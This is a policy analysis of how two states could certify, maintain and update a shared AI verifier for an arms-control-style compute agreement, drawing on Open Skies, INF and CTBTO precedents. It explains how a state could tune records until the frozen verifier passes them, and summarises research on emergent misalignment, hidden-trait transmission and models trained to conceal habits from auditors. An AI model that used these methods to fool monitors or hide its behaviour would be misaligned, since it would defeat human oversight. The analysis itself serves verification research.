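Suppose the base model is four months behind when A and B choose it, certification takes a year, and the verifier then serves for a year. By the end it is 28 months behind, which is seven doublings, or a factor of 128. With the cybersecurity lag, the factor would be closer to 200.

### What task length says about checking

A frozen verifier still catches every kind of violation it caught on its first day, as long as B keeps committing those violations and describing them in the same way. Falling behind by a factor of eight on task length therefore does not make it eight times worse at checking records.

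Task length is a crude measure even of what a model can do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mostly involve software and are tidier than real jobs, and their lengths are based on how long they take people with little background on the particular project. The measured horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies values from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success and about 70 minutes at 80 per cent.

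Naam argues that the benchmarks overstate how well models do real work. From data that OpenAI and Google published on their own research tasks, he calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on the benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

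OpenAI's figures look different at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks twice as long. In both months, the success rate was about ten percentage points lower on the longer tasks, so a gain of more than 20 points equals roughly two doublings of task length in seven months, which is close to the benchmark pace.

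This difference matters for A and B because cheating requires less reliability than verifying. B can test many wordings on its home copy of the verifier and file whichever one passes, so a model that succeeds one time in ten is enough. The verifier has to judge nearly every record correctly on the first reading. B therefore benefits from the ability that grows quickly, while the verifier depends on the one that may be growing slowly.

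Progress also varies between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with a difficult strategy video game to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic level. Gains are smaller on work that is harder to mark. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch gave six models, including the two that top its index, real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

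### Fixed detectors and tests that went stale

Malware detectors are the usual example of classifiers that become less accurate over time. When engineers train a detector on programs collected up to a certain date and test it on later ones, its accuracy usually falls, partly because malware writers change their programs to evade it. If the engineers mix old and new programs before splitting them into training and test sets, the test overestimates the detector's accuracy, because the detector has learned from examples it would not have had in service.

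A frozen verifier could catch a falling share of violations without any change in its test scores. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of the kinds of violation its designers knew about and 40 per cent of newer kinds. If newer kinds make up 30 per cent of real violations after a year, it catches about 79 per cent overall. If they make up 60 per cent after two years, it catches 62 per cent. It would still score 95 per cent on the original test set, and the two states might take that as proof that nothing had changed.

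A and B could estimate the rate of decay before they freeze a verifier. Each could turn old logs from its data centres into records, train a trial version on those up to the end of 2024, and test it on each quarter of 2025 and 2026. If it caught 95 per cent of known violations in the first quarter and 80 per cent in the last, the states would have a better basis for choosing a term than METR's task lengths. The test would still understate the decay, because nobody had yet tried to fool a verifier when the data centres produced the logs.

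Tests of AI systems have become outdated within months. METR's task set of January 2026 had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more. By March, METR (2026) described the set as saturating, which made the results depend more and more on choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent but had less effect on older ones. METR needed harder tasks by November.

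A narrower test became outdated even faster. It measures how long a task a model can do when it must answer at once, without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its designers forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra can probably already do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes, and the model had nearly exhausted the test. If A and B want their verifier to look for signs of concealment in a model's written reasoning, it will have less to read as models become able to do more without writing anything down.

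A verifier's decline is harder to notice than that of a test every model passes, because a verifier that passes every record may be doing so because nobody is cheating. MIRI assessed that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them in 2026, even though evaluators can replace their tests whenever they like. There is less evidence about one AI system watching another. In experiments by METR (2026), the relative strength of the two models affected how accurately the watcher spotted a hidden task. None of this work tested a language model frozen for a year on records from a changing industry, so the decay rate of A and B's verifier is a guess until they measure it.

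### What could slow the ageing

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Today's computers cannot find the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, but a home computer from the 1970s could check a proposed pair by multiplying them, no matter how capable the system that found them was. If A and B can turn a compliance question into a check of this kind, a frozen program can keep performing it as the monitored systems improve.

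A program can't calculate what a research run is for, and the evidence on how well models judge such questions is not encouraging. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a form of checking. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models have improved most in coding and mathematics, where a program can mark the answers during training. The verifier would presumably share this weakness, since the training that improves the monitored models also improves the verifier's base model.

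A third answer, "more evidence needed", would let the verifier pass on doubtful records without starting an inquiry. The state could then agree to have a sample of the run repeated on trusted machines, or hand over the power readings. Baker and colleagues also list interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers, which need little preparation. They suggest that a refusal to cooperate could itself count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation.

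Allowing the verifier a third answer, a request for more evidence, raises the most that a verdict can reveal from one bit to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which is tolerable. The workload is a bigger problem. Suppose B files 1,000 records a month, and the verifier asks for more evidence on any record unlike those it learned from. In the first month it might ask about 20. If the share of unfamiliar records grew by ten percentage points every six months, B's officials would face 320 requests a month after a year and a half, and every answer would reveal something about B's industry. The verifier would miss fewer violations, but the two states would be doing much of its work by hand.

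The agreement could instead limit what the verifier has to recognize. Baker and colleagues confine their own proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which excludes most small, messy experiments. MIRI mentions chips designed solely for running finished models, which would make it harder to disguise a training run as ordinary use. The strictest version would list the permitted kinds of run, each with its own form, and flag everything else. The verifier could then be years out of date and still let little through. This would disadvantage the state whose laboratories change their methods more often, because it would have to request additions to the list, and its rival could delay them.

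MIRI also points out that if an agreement slowed progress at the frontier, evaluators might catch up. If limits on training lengthened the doubling time from four months to twelve, a verifier frozen for three years would fall three doublings behind instead of nine. But A and B can't count on that when they choose their first baseline. The limits will slow the laboratories only if both sides obey them, and the verifier has to be good enough to check compliance while the laboratories are still advancing at their present speed.

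## How joint bodies have approved new cameras and software

A and B can keep their verifier from falling far behind only if their joint board approves updates quickly. The board's four-month review of B's patch was only an illustration. Real bodies with rival members have mostly taken years to introduce new equipment, although some final approvals took days.

### Digital cameras for Open Skies flights

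The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, allowed 34 countries, including the United States and Russia, to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take photographs. The cameras could record no detail finer than 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck. A commission in Vienna ran the treaty by consensus, so every member had a veto. The commission could approve new versions of sensor types the treaty already allowed without further ratification by parliaments.

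In 2005 the aircraft still used black-and-white film and 1960s technology. The commission's working group on sensors had not functioned for more than seven years, according to OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010), a speech by the group's American chair. The group resumed work in 2005, when three of the commission's technical decisions were about to expire and had to be rewritten.

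*Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) reports that intensive work on digital cameras began in 2006. Spitzer, a Hamburg physicist, had attended the group's meetings as an observer. Brookings, the American think tank, dates the first mention of digital sensors in the commission's documents to 2007. Film was also running out, and by 2010 Kodak had announced it was discontinuing two of the three types it made for these flights.

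The working group heard from seven camera manufacturers in early 2008, and in April its chair circulated a draft rule. A US diplomatic cable from that August, published in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008), reports that every country except Russia accepted the draft. Russia withheld its consent in May and sent comments in July. The United States then flew several digital cameras over a test target and shared the images with all members, and the group held a workshop to practise analysing such images. The commission adopted the main rule in May 2010. According to Spitzer's *Open Skies in Turbulence* (2011), it took four years of discussions and tests to overcome reservations, mainly Russia's.

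A review conference in June 2010 accepted that the members had to give up film. Its *Final Document of the Second Review Conference* (OSCE, 2010) called for a plan to buy and certify digital sensors within three years.

The commission avoided a treaty amendment by placing digital cameras in an existing category, video cameras. Its members could defend this classification because the 30-centimetre limit stayed the same. But as Spitzer points out, digital images also brought colour and easier processing, which film had not offered. A and B would face the same choice whenever they had to decide whether a change to the verifier was technical or substantive.

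Certifying a particular camera then took five steps:

1. The owner flies the camera over striped targets to find the heights at which it records detail of 30 centimetres and no finer.
2. It sends the other members documents on the camera, the processing software and the test flights.
3. It demonstrates the certification procedure to them.
4. The members meet to settle any remaining questions.
5. Their experts watch the final demonstration, confirm the permitted heights and sign.

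Members can switch to a sharper camera without seeing more detail, largely because a sharper camera has to fly higher. During real flights, inspectors from the observed country are on board to check the height. After landing, both sides watch the images being processed, the raw data being erased and a test of whether the erasure worked. A and B could copy the supervised erasure, but no setting like altitude would hold a language model's ability at an agreed level. The nearest equivalent is the envelope's cap on changed verdicts.

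### The missing American signature

The 2010 rules did not lead to a certified camera immediately. Turkey objected to any agenda that mentioned Cyprus's application to join the treaty, and Greece and others objected to leaving it out. The dispute stopped most of the commission's work from January 2011 to July 2012, though a few decisions in October 2011 allowed the next year's flights to go ahead. A two-member board would have no third country to bring in an unrelated dispute like this one, but A or B could still delay a patch until the other made a concession on trade or Taiwan.

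Russia presented the first digital camera for certification in 2013. It consisted of forty small cameras built from ordinary consumer parts. According to DefenseMirror's *Russia To Use Digital Video Cameras On Surveillance Flights*, Russian officials reported about 300 flight and ground tests over three years, a preliminary session with 50 foreign experts, and approval by experts from 22 countries. The US government then took eight months to sign. Spitzer attributes the delay to agencies in Washington that suspected the camera gathered more information than film. Those who argued that the 30-centimetre limit was the same on either medium eventually won, and the camera made its first treaty flight in July 2014.

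The argument returned in 2016, when Russia asked to put digital sensors on a larger aircraft. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that digital techniques would give Russia a significant advantage in studying American bases and infrastructure. Brookings reports that officials from the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, saying that the treaty allowed the sensors and that they added no new capability. Congress had already slowed approvals. Bell and Wier's *Open Skies Treaty* (2019) describes a 2014 requirement that the administration report to Congress at least 30 days before approving any change to a Russian aircraft or sensor. A year later Congress raised the period to 90 days. If A's parliament wanted the same notice, the 90 days would have to run alongside the board's tests and trial, or the four-month process would take seven months.

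In September 2018, 72 experts from 23 countries spent ten days at Kubinka, an airfield near Moscow, examining the Tu-214ON, a new Russian aircraft with a digital camera. On 11 September every delegation except the American one signed the certificate. The aircraft could not fly under the treaty without a unanimous vote.

Sergei Ryzhkov, the Russian official responsible, said that the American delegation gave no reasons for its refusal and cited direct instructions from Washington. In TASS's *US refuses to certify Russian plane for Open Skies Treaty inspections*, he accused the United States of putting politics above the treaty because its own aircraft were five to seven years behind.

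According to Reif (2018), in *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*, the United States gave its explanation a week later. Under Secretary of State Andrea Thompson told the Senate that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. She did not say what they had discussed or why the government had not consulted them earlier. On 19 September the United States told the other members that it would sign, and it signed on 24 September (Spitzer gives the 26th).

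No technical fault came to light. A State Department official said the review had confirmed that the aircraft and sensor met every requirement, and the United States had already accepted the same camera on two older Russian aircraft. A purely technical reason for the refusal is therefore hard to believe, though this doesn't prove Ryzhkov's version. Even after sending experts to a ten-day examination, a state could still block approval with one instruction from its capital.

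The certificate was of no immediate use, because no regular treaty flights took place in 2018. A separate dispute between Russia and Georgia had prevented the members from agreeing on a flight schedule. Flights resumed in 2019. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights, and Russia left in December 2021. Most flights were by NATO countries over Russia and Belarus or by Russia over NATO countries, so the remaining members lost the treaty's main use.

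The United States left the Open Skies Treaty at about the time its own digital cameras were due for certification. Spitzer had expected certification in autumn 2020 or spring 2021, about ten years after the commission settled the rules. The delay came mostly from slow American procurement rather than rivals' vetoes. A presidential directive ordered the purchase in 2012, Congress approved the money in stages from 2013, and the Air Force did not award a contract until 2016. According to Bell and Wier, the United States failed to complete about a third of its planned missions over Russia in 2017. Its two observation aircraft dated from the 1960s, and a cabin fire had forced one mission to make an emergency landing.

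### An X-ray scanner at a missile factory

The United States and the Soviet Union settled an earlier dispute over an inspection device in about five weeks. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned their missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, to check that no banned SS-20s left disguised as SS-25s, a similar long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, according to a history of the inspections hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The United States built CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railway wagon, to detect that difference without unpacking every missile.

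The Soviet side had to approve the scanner's documents, and later the equipment and its operating procedures. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum on how to use the scanner. In late February 1990, with the machine in place, Soviet officials raised concerns about the storage of its images on magnetic tape, the joint procedures and X-ray safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990), they did so because Moscow wanted to be sure that the machine did not photograph more of a missile than it needed to establish its size.

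This was a dispute about certification in the arms-control sense, because the Soviet Union, as the inspected side, feared that the new scanner would reveal secrets. The American commander replied that the treaty and the memorandum already authorised it. The United States considered the scanner operational, but the Soviet Union said it did not fully match the agreed description.

On 1 March a wagon carrying a missile left the factory. The two sides agreed to keep it under constant watch in a building in the American compound while their governments discussed the matter. On 9 March Soviet officials announced they would move it out, and two more missiles followed without a scan. The American inspectors photographed the scene, and at their request the Soviets opened a canister, as the treaty allowed. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister.

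Both governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, who spent five days on the technical questions. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner was allowed to do. The scanner was working by the end of March, according to the Federation of American Scientists history.

Inspectors could still check the factory during the dispute by an older method. Until the scanner worked, they could examine canisters from the outside and open up to eight a year at random. Both governments also had a broader reason to settle, because they were negotiating START and hoped to sign it that year. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Bush administration feared critics would use the episode to attack the new treaty.

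A and B's quorum signature would prevent either state from declaring a new baseline operational alone, but it would not settle whether the baseline matched the approved description, which was the Soviet complaint. Experts settled that question for a scanner in five days by comparing the machine with a document. Two states that disagreed about what a retrained model had learned would have no document precise enough to compare the model with.

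### Stations and software for the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which runs a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions, has the most sustained record of upgrades. Its members include the United States, Russia and China. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions and opened for signature in 1996, but it is not in force because some of the countries that must ratify it have not. By September 2025 it had 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025).

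The network will have 337 facilities when complete, most of them stations that record ground vibrations, sound in the sea or air, or radioactive particles and gases. The organisation certifies each new facility after it has been shown to meet every technical specification (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, *CTBTO*, 2012). A seismic station, for example, must take at least 40 measurements a second, deliver them within five minutes and have data available more than 98 per cent of the time. It must also authenticate its data, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, and report whether the equipment vault is open.

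These requirements specify performance rather than a particular instrument, so engineers can replace a worn-out seismometer and measure the new one against the same figures. It is less clear how much of the original certification the organisation repeats after each replacement. Installing and upgrading stations has cost about $558 million, or 18 per cent of everything the organisation has spent (CTBTO, 2025). The verifier's hardware could have a similar list of required measurements. A seismometer that meets its specification has little opportunity to do anything else, but A and B would also have to worry about functions of the verifier that the list leaves out.

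The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where programs look for events and human analysts review the results. In mid-2005 the centre began replacing its ageing computers with machines running Linux, an operating system whose source code anyone can read. The project took five years. According to the CTBTO, most of the conversion was routine, though there was a lot of it. But engineers had to rewrite programs that had no Linux version or whose source code was no longer available, including large parts of the software that analyses radioactive particles and gases.

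A more ambitious project, to redesign the software that processes vibration and sound data, entered its main design phase in January 2014. Experts from member states met each year until April 2017 to review the designs. Breitenfellner, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *The International Data Centre Re-engineering Project, Phase 2*, expected programming to begin in early 2019 and take about four years. Arnal, Zachar and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on the modernization of the IDC seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data*, report that it is now due to continue until 2028. They call the existing code brittle, expensive to maintain and increasingly difficult to update. The tool that analysts use every day relies on technologies that modern operating systems are phasing out.

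The replacement comes largely from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, so an organisation with Russian and Chinese members is preparing to rely on US software. Sandia publishes the source code, which presumably helps because any member can check it for anything suspicious. The centre adapts each release to its own data and has users try it out. The version it received in January 2025 went through the fifth round of user tests from 11 June to 11 July.

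LocOO3D, a part of the new system, calculates where an event took place. In May 2025 the centre began designing a plan to validate it. The centre needs to measure the program's accuracy and make sure that the automatic system and the analysts' tool give consistent locations. This could matter a good deal if the treaty comes into force, because a state may then ask for an inspection of the area where it suspects an explosion.

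Breitenfellner and colleagues warned that even small configuration changes can subtly affect results, and that engineers often made them by editing files or database tables directly. In the new design, a change takes effect only after someone installs it as a software update, and users can look up earlier settings.

### NET-VISA beside the human analysts

NET-VISA is the closest precedent for changing the model inside a shared verifier. An earthquake or explosion reaches dozens of stations at different times, mixed with the noise of traffic, waves and smaller tremors. The centre's software has to decide which signals belong to the same event. Since the data centre's early years a program called Global Association has done this. NET-VISA is a machine-learning tool that does the same job with probabilities. For the signals D recorded in some period, it looks for the set of events E that makes

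P(E | D) ∝ P(E) × P(D | E)

as large as possible. P(E) is the prior, the probability of those events before anyone looks at the signals. P(D | E) is the probability that those events, together with ordinary noise, would have produced the signals. The program can't try every possible set of events, so it uses shortcuts to search for a good one.

The prior can decide a close case. Suppose, with invented figures, that three faint signals could come from one small explosion or from three unrelated bits of noise. If the prior for an explosion there is 0.001, and an explosion would produce such signals one time in five, the explosion scores 0.0002. If the noise explanation scores 0.00005, the program reports an event. But if an update lowered the prior to 0.0001, the explosion would score 0.00002 and the program would report nothing. A country that suspected its neighbour of testing would want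 to know about such an update. The priors are still changing. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, September 2025) describes work on adding "long term priors" to the program.

NET-VISA started as a conference poster, in 2009 according to Mialle, Feitio and colleagues (*NET-VISA from Cradle to Adulthood*, 2020) or in 2011 according to Le Bras (*machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood*, 2019). Engineers and experts from member states then compared it with the old program on recorded data, using the analysts' final list of events as the standard. Le Bras, Kushida and colleagues (*NET-VISA, a Bayesian method next-generation automatic association software*, 2017) report that NET-VISA matched 10 per cent more of those events and that the share of missed events fell by 40 per cent. These figures imply that the old program missed 20 to 25 per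 cent of the events and NET-VISA missed 12 to 15 per cent, depending on whether the 10 per cent is relative or in percentage points.

The standard may have favoured the old program, since the analysts had normally started from that program's list. Mialle and colleagues report that NET-VISA also found some events that the analysts had missed.

After these results, the centre kept the old program and, from July 2017, ran NET-VISA in parallel to produce a separate list of events. From January 2018 analysts reviewed the official list first and then saw only the additional events that NET-VISA proposed. NET-VISA could add an event to the final bulletin only if an analyst accepted it, and it could not remove any. In January 2020 the old program was still producing the official list. Mialle and colleagues wrote that NET-VISA could replace the old program if the organisation gained enough confidence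 in the new one.

Le Bras and colleagues attribute this caution to how widely member states and seismologists use the bulletins. They don't mention any government objecting. By 2023 the organisation was treating NET-VISA as software that needed regular upkeep. CTBTO's *Software Development and Maintenance of NET-VISA* (2023), an invitation to suppliers, offered a one-year contract with two optional one-year extensions. The services had to come from countries that had signed the treaty. This rule keeps countries outside the treaty away from the code but doesn't balance the influence of rival members.

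The board's 60-day trial already copies the parallel running. A and B could also let a new model add flags without removing any. If the old version flagged 10 records and the new one flagged 5 others, investigators would look into all 15. This would protect A against an update that overlooked violations, but it would not help B with the chip-count bug, because the patch for that bug is meant to remove false flags.

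The human check is much harder to copy. The analysts who check NET-VISA's results can look at the signals because member states have agreed to share them. Nobody may look at A's and B's records unless there is an inquiry, so a person can't discard a mistaken flag without one. Each extra flag exposes one of the states' files, and B would have good reason to resist a model that produced more flags.

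The stakes are also lower in Vienna. The organisation supplies data and lists of events, and each member decides for itself whether another country has broken the ban. A mistaken entry in the bulletin does not open an inquiry by itself. Even after the treaty takes effect, the organisation's Executive Council would have to approve a request for an on-site inspection, as Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* explains. But a flag from A and B's verifier starts an inquiry directly. If states take this long to trust a new program that only advises them, they may well take longer to trust one that can start an inquiry.

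The test-ban treaty offers another way to avoid arguments over whose software is right. Breitenfellner and colleagues note that it requires the data centre to run programs supplied by member states and to issue the results as those states' own products. The states therefore don't have to agree on a single program. A and B could each install their own model, but only if neither verdict was binding. Otherwise A could supply a model that flagged nearly everything B filed.

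### How long the changes took

The times in the table run from the earliest dated step of each change to its first use or approval, so some include years of design as well as the wait for other states.

| Change | Start | End | Elapsed | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CargoScan dispute | Late February 1990 | End of March 1990 | About 5 weeks | Soviet concerns about images and procedures |
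| Approval of the Tu-214ON | 2 September 2018 | 24 September 2018 | About 3 weeks | American refusal to sign |
| First digital camera under Open Skies | 2006 | July 2014 | About 8 years | Drafting the rules, Cyprus, American signature |
| Data centre's move to Linux | Mid-2005 | 2010 | 5 years | Amount of code, missing source |
| Data centre's new software | January 2014 | Planned for 2028 | About 14 years | Programming that has overrun by about five years |
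| NET-VISA beside analysts | 2009 or 2011 | January 2018 | About 7 to 9 years | Development, testing, caution |

Rivals dealt with a specific device in weeks once they had agreed on the procedure and both governments wanted a result. When the process took years, most of that time went into writing rules for a new kind of device, finding money and finishing software.

For the first Open Skies camera, the Cyprus dispute and the American delay account for about 26 months, or roughly a quarter of the total. That is probably the most they added, since Russian engineers could test the camera while the commission was deadlocked. It is harder to say how much of the time before 2010 was due to politics. Russia may have blocked the draft rule in 2008 because it distrusted the proposal, found technical problems, or both.

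A and B would save time by agreeing on tests and paperwork before the verifier enters service. They would have one system to maintain instead of several hundred stations, and two governments to satisfy instead of 34. Some engineering delays would remain, however much the two sides trusted each other. It took 37 months to replace the data centre's tool for tracking how small an event the network could detect, even though this was a modest change with a known purpose and a friendly supplier. NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute, shared a prototype in December 2021 and formally donated the program in January 2025, the month the centre put it into internal use. At the pace of the monitored AI systems, 37 months would be about nine doublings.

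The last stage of NET-VISA's introduction is the most useful comparison for the board's procedure. By July 2017 the program had passed its tests against the old one. The parallel list ran for about six months before analysts began using it, three times as long as the board's 60-day trial. Two years later the old program was still the main one. If the board's trial also lasted six months, B's patch would take about eight months.

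## Whether a small update is easier to audit than full retraining

If the joint board takes months over every new version, A and B will want to know which updates deserve a shorter review. The obvious candidate is an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original model unchanged. The sample envelope already lets either state retrain an adapter without the board but bars changes to the original weights. This rule makes sense if a small update is easier to check than a full retraining, but the evidence for that is mixed.

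### How an adapter works

A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. To process text, it multiplies lists of numbers by these matrices again and again. A typical matrix W might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and full fine-tuning can change any number in it. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

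W′ = W + BA.

The letters A and B are the standard names for the thin matrices and don't refer to the two states. The first matrix has 4,096 rows and r columns, and the second has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the adapter's rank. At rank 8, each holds 32,768 numbers, so training sets 65,536 new numbers. W has about 16.8 million, so the adapter is 0.39 per cent of its size.

The adapter can still alter every weight the model uses. For example, a rank-1 adapter for a 3-by-3 matrix could consist of the column (1, 2, 3) and the row (0.1, 0.2, 0.3). Multiplying these six numbers together changes all nine weights, by amounts from 0.1 to 0.9. The rank limits only the pattern of the changes. At rank 1, every row of the change is a multiple of the same row, and at rank 8 every row is a weighted sum of the same eight rows.

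An adapter usually covers many matrices at once. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, puts a rank-1 adapter for a model with eight billion weights at about 3 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter would need about 24 million, or 0.3 per cent of the model, and a rank-256 adapter 700 million, or nearly 9 per cent. Because the size grows with the rank, A and B would have to write the rank into their agreement.

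The main advantage for change control is that the original model keeps its hash. A and B can confirm that the 16-gigabyte file is the one they certified, and review a new file of about 48 megabytes. They can also undo the update exactly by removing the new file, if they never merged it into W. Adding BA to W and later subtracting it would leave small rounding errors, so the hash would no longer match. One machine can hold several adapters for the same model, so the board could run the old and new versions side by side without installing a second model.

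An adapter's strength can also be adjusted. In W + s·BA, setting s to 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the updated one, and 0.5 gives a version halfway between. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) proposes mixing old and new weights like this to reduce the new mistakes an update introduces. With an adapter, the two states could do this by changing only s.

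### How much an adapter can learn

Thinking Machines compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, mainly on examples of following instructions and reasoning. The adapters did just as well on small and medium-sized datasets but learned more slowly when the data exceeded their capacity. Baseten (2025), which sells AI computing services, found a similar limit when it tested adapters on writing up medical consultations. With 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning, while ranks 8 and above matched it.

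A and B would train on a few thousand short records, so rank 8 should be plenty and may even be too high. If the training scores only the verdict, 4,000 records supply at most 4,000 bits of information, while a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters has 750 parameters for each record. That leaves a lot of room for behaviors that nobody meant to teach, or that one state taught on purpose.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can also produce equal scores but leave weight matrices with very different structures (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*). The board therefore shouldn't assume that an adapter's test results predict what full fine-tuning on the same records would do.

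### Narrow lessons with broad effects

A small training file can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject it covers. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security holes. The new model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as intended. But it also gave harmful answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to coding, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the share was about 50 per cent. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

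The effect depends on the training examples. Models trained on secure code did not turn harmful in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. This is somewhat reassuring for A and B, whose training examples would mostly carry correct verdicts. But a batch of wrongly labelled records might do more damage than its size suggests.

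In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights. They found that smaller adapters had larger side effects. They trained adapters of several ranks on the same 6,000 insecure examples and sampled 800 answers from each to eight unrelated questions. The share of harmful answers was 10.4 per cent at rank 1, 7.4 at rank 8, 5.1 at rank 32 and 1.3 at rank 64, compared with 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning. The rank-1 adapter also learned the intended task less well than the rank-64 one.

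They suggest that the model already has a general tendency to play a malicious character, and that a very small adapter strengthens this tendency because it lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. Measurements of the adapters fit this account. After training on insecure code, the change aligned with the pattern associated with malicious answers 3.7 times as strongly as expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times after training on secure code. A and B could scan each new adapter for known patterns like this one.

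The results do not show that small adapters are always riskier. The versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights did not show the peak at low rank, and full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice still led to harmful answers about 22 per cent of the time. The work covers one family of models, and some results come from a single training run.

The effect can also depend on trivial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made the 14-billion-weight model broadly misaligned with a rank-1 adapter and risky financial advice. Training it on about 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to cure it so thoroughly that a second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. If the compliant records in A and B's training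 set were longer than the violations, the verifier might similarly learn something about length.

Reading the training data does not rule out such effects. According to *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, training on number sequences produced by a misaligned model can pass on the misalignment, even after a filter removes numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. This is one more reason for A and B to generate invented records with a simple shared program instead of another language model.

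All of these experiments used models that answer open questions. A verifier with two permitted answers cannot give violent advice, so a broad side effect would probably appear as wrong verdicts on types of record that the update was not supposed to affect. None of the studies measured that. The board may be able to choose which types of record to check. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted which questions a model would answer badly after narrow fine-tuning, using only its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) from before the training.

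### Comparing the model before and after

A and B would always have the previous version to compare with the new one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show how much such a comparison can reveal. They ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through models from before and after a narrow fine-tuning. For the first five tokens of each sample, they subtracted the old activations from the new ones and averaged the differences. They translated this average into the words it most resembled, and also magnified it and added it to the new model's activations to see what the model would write.

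One model had been trained on false facts about baking cakes. The difference between it and the original model pointed to words such as "Culinary", and magnifying that difference made the model answer a request for a joke with instructions for baking a cake. An AI agent that had these clues and could ask the two models five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91 per cent of 33 models. The best agent without the clues did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

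This would help A if B described an update falsely. If B submitted an adapter about chip counts and the difference pointed to weather forecasting, A would know what to ask. It would help less against a blind spot within the declared subject, because the clues would point to workload records with or without the blind spot. The agents also had more trouble identifying details than subjects, earning one of the two top grades for only 30 per cent of models.

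The traces are easy to remove. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training examples with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent could reliably name the subject of the training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. The method therefore works best on a narrow adapter whose makers did not disguise it, and would probably reveal little about a broad retraining.

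B could also learn more about A's informant from the adapter than from changed verdicts, because magnifying the adapter's effect tends to produce text resembling the hidden examples. A could prevent this by mixing unrelated text into those examples, but B would then lose one of its better ways of checking the adapter.

Auditors do considerably worse when someone has tried to hide the change. To measure this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models by using rank-64 adapters to give a 70-billion-weight model one of 14 hidden habits, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then training it not to admit the habit. An auditing agent questioned each model and had ten guesses at its habit. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs by questioning alone and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. On the models that were hardest to audit,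 the average across all tools was 22.2 per cent.

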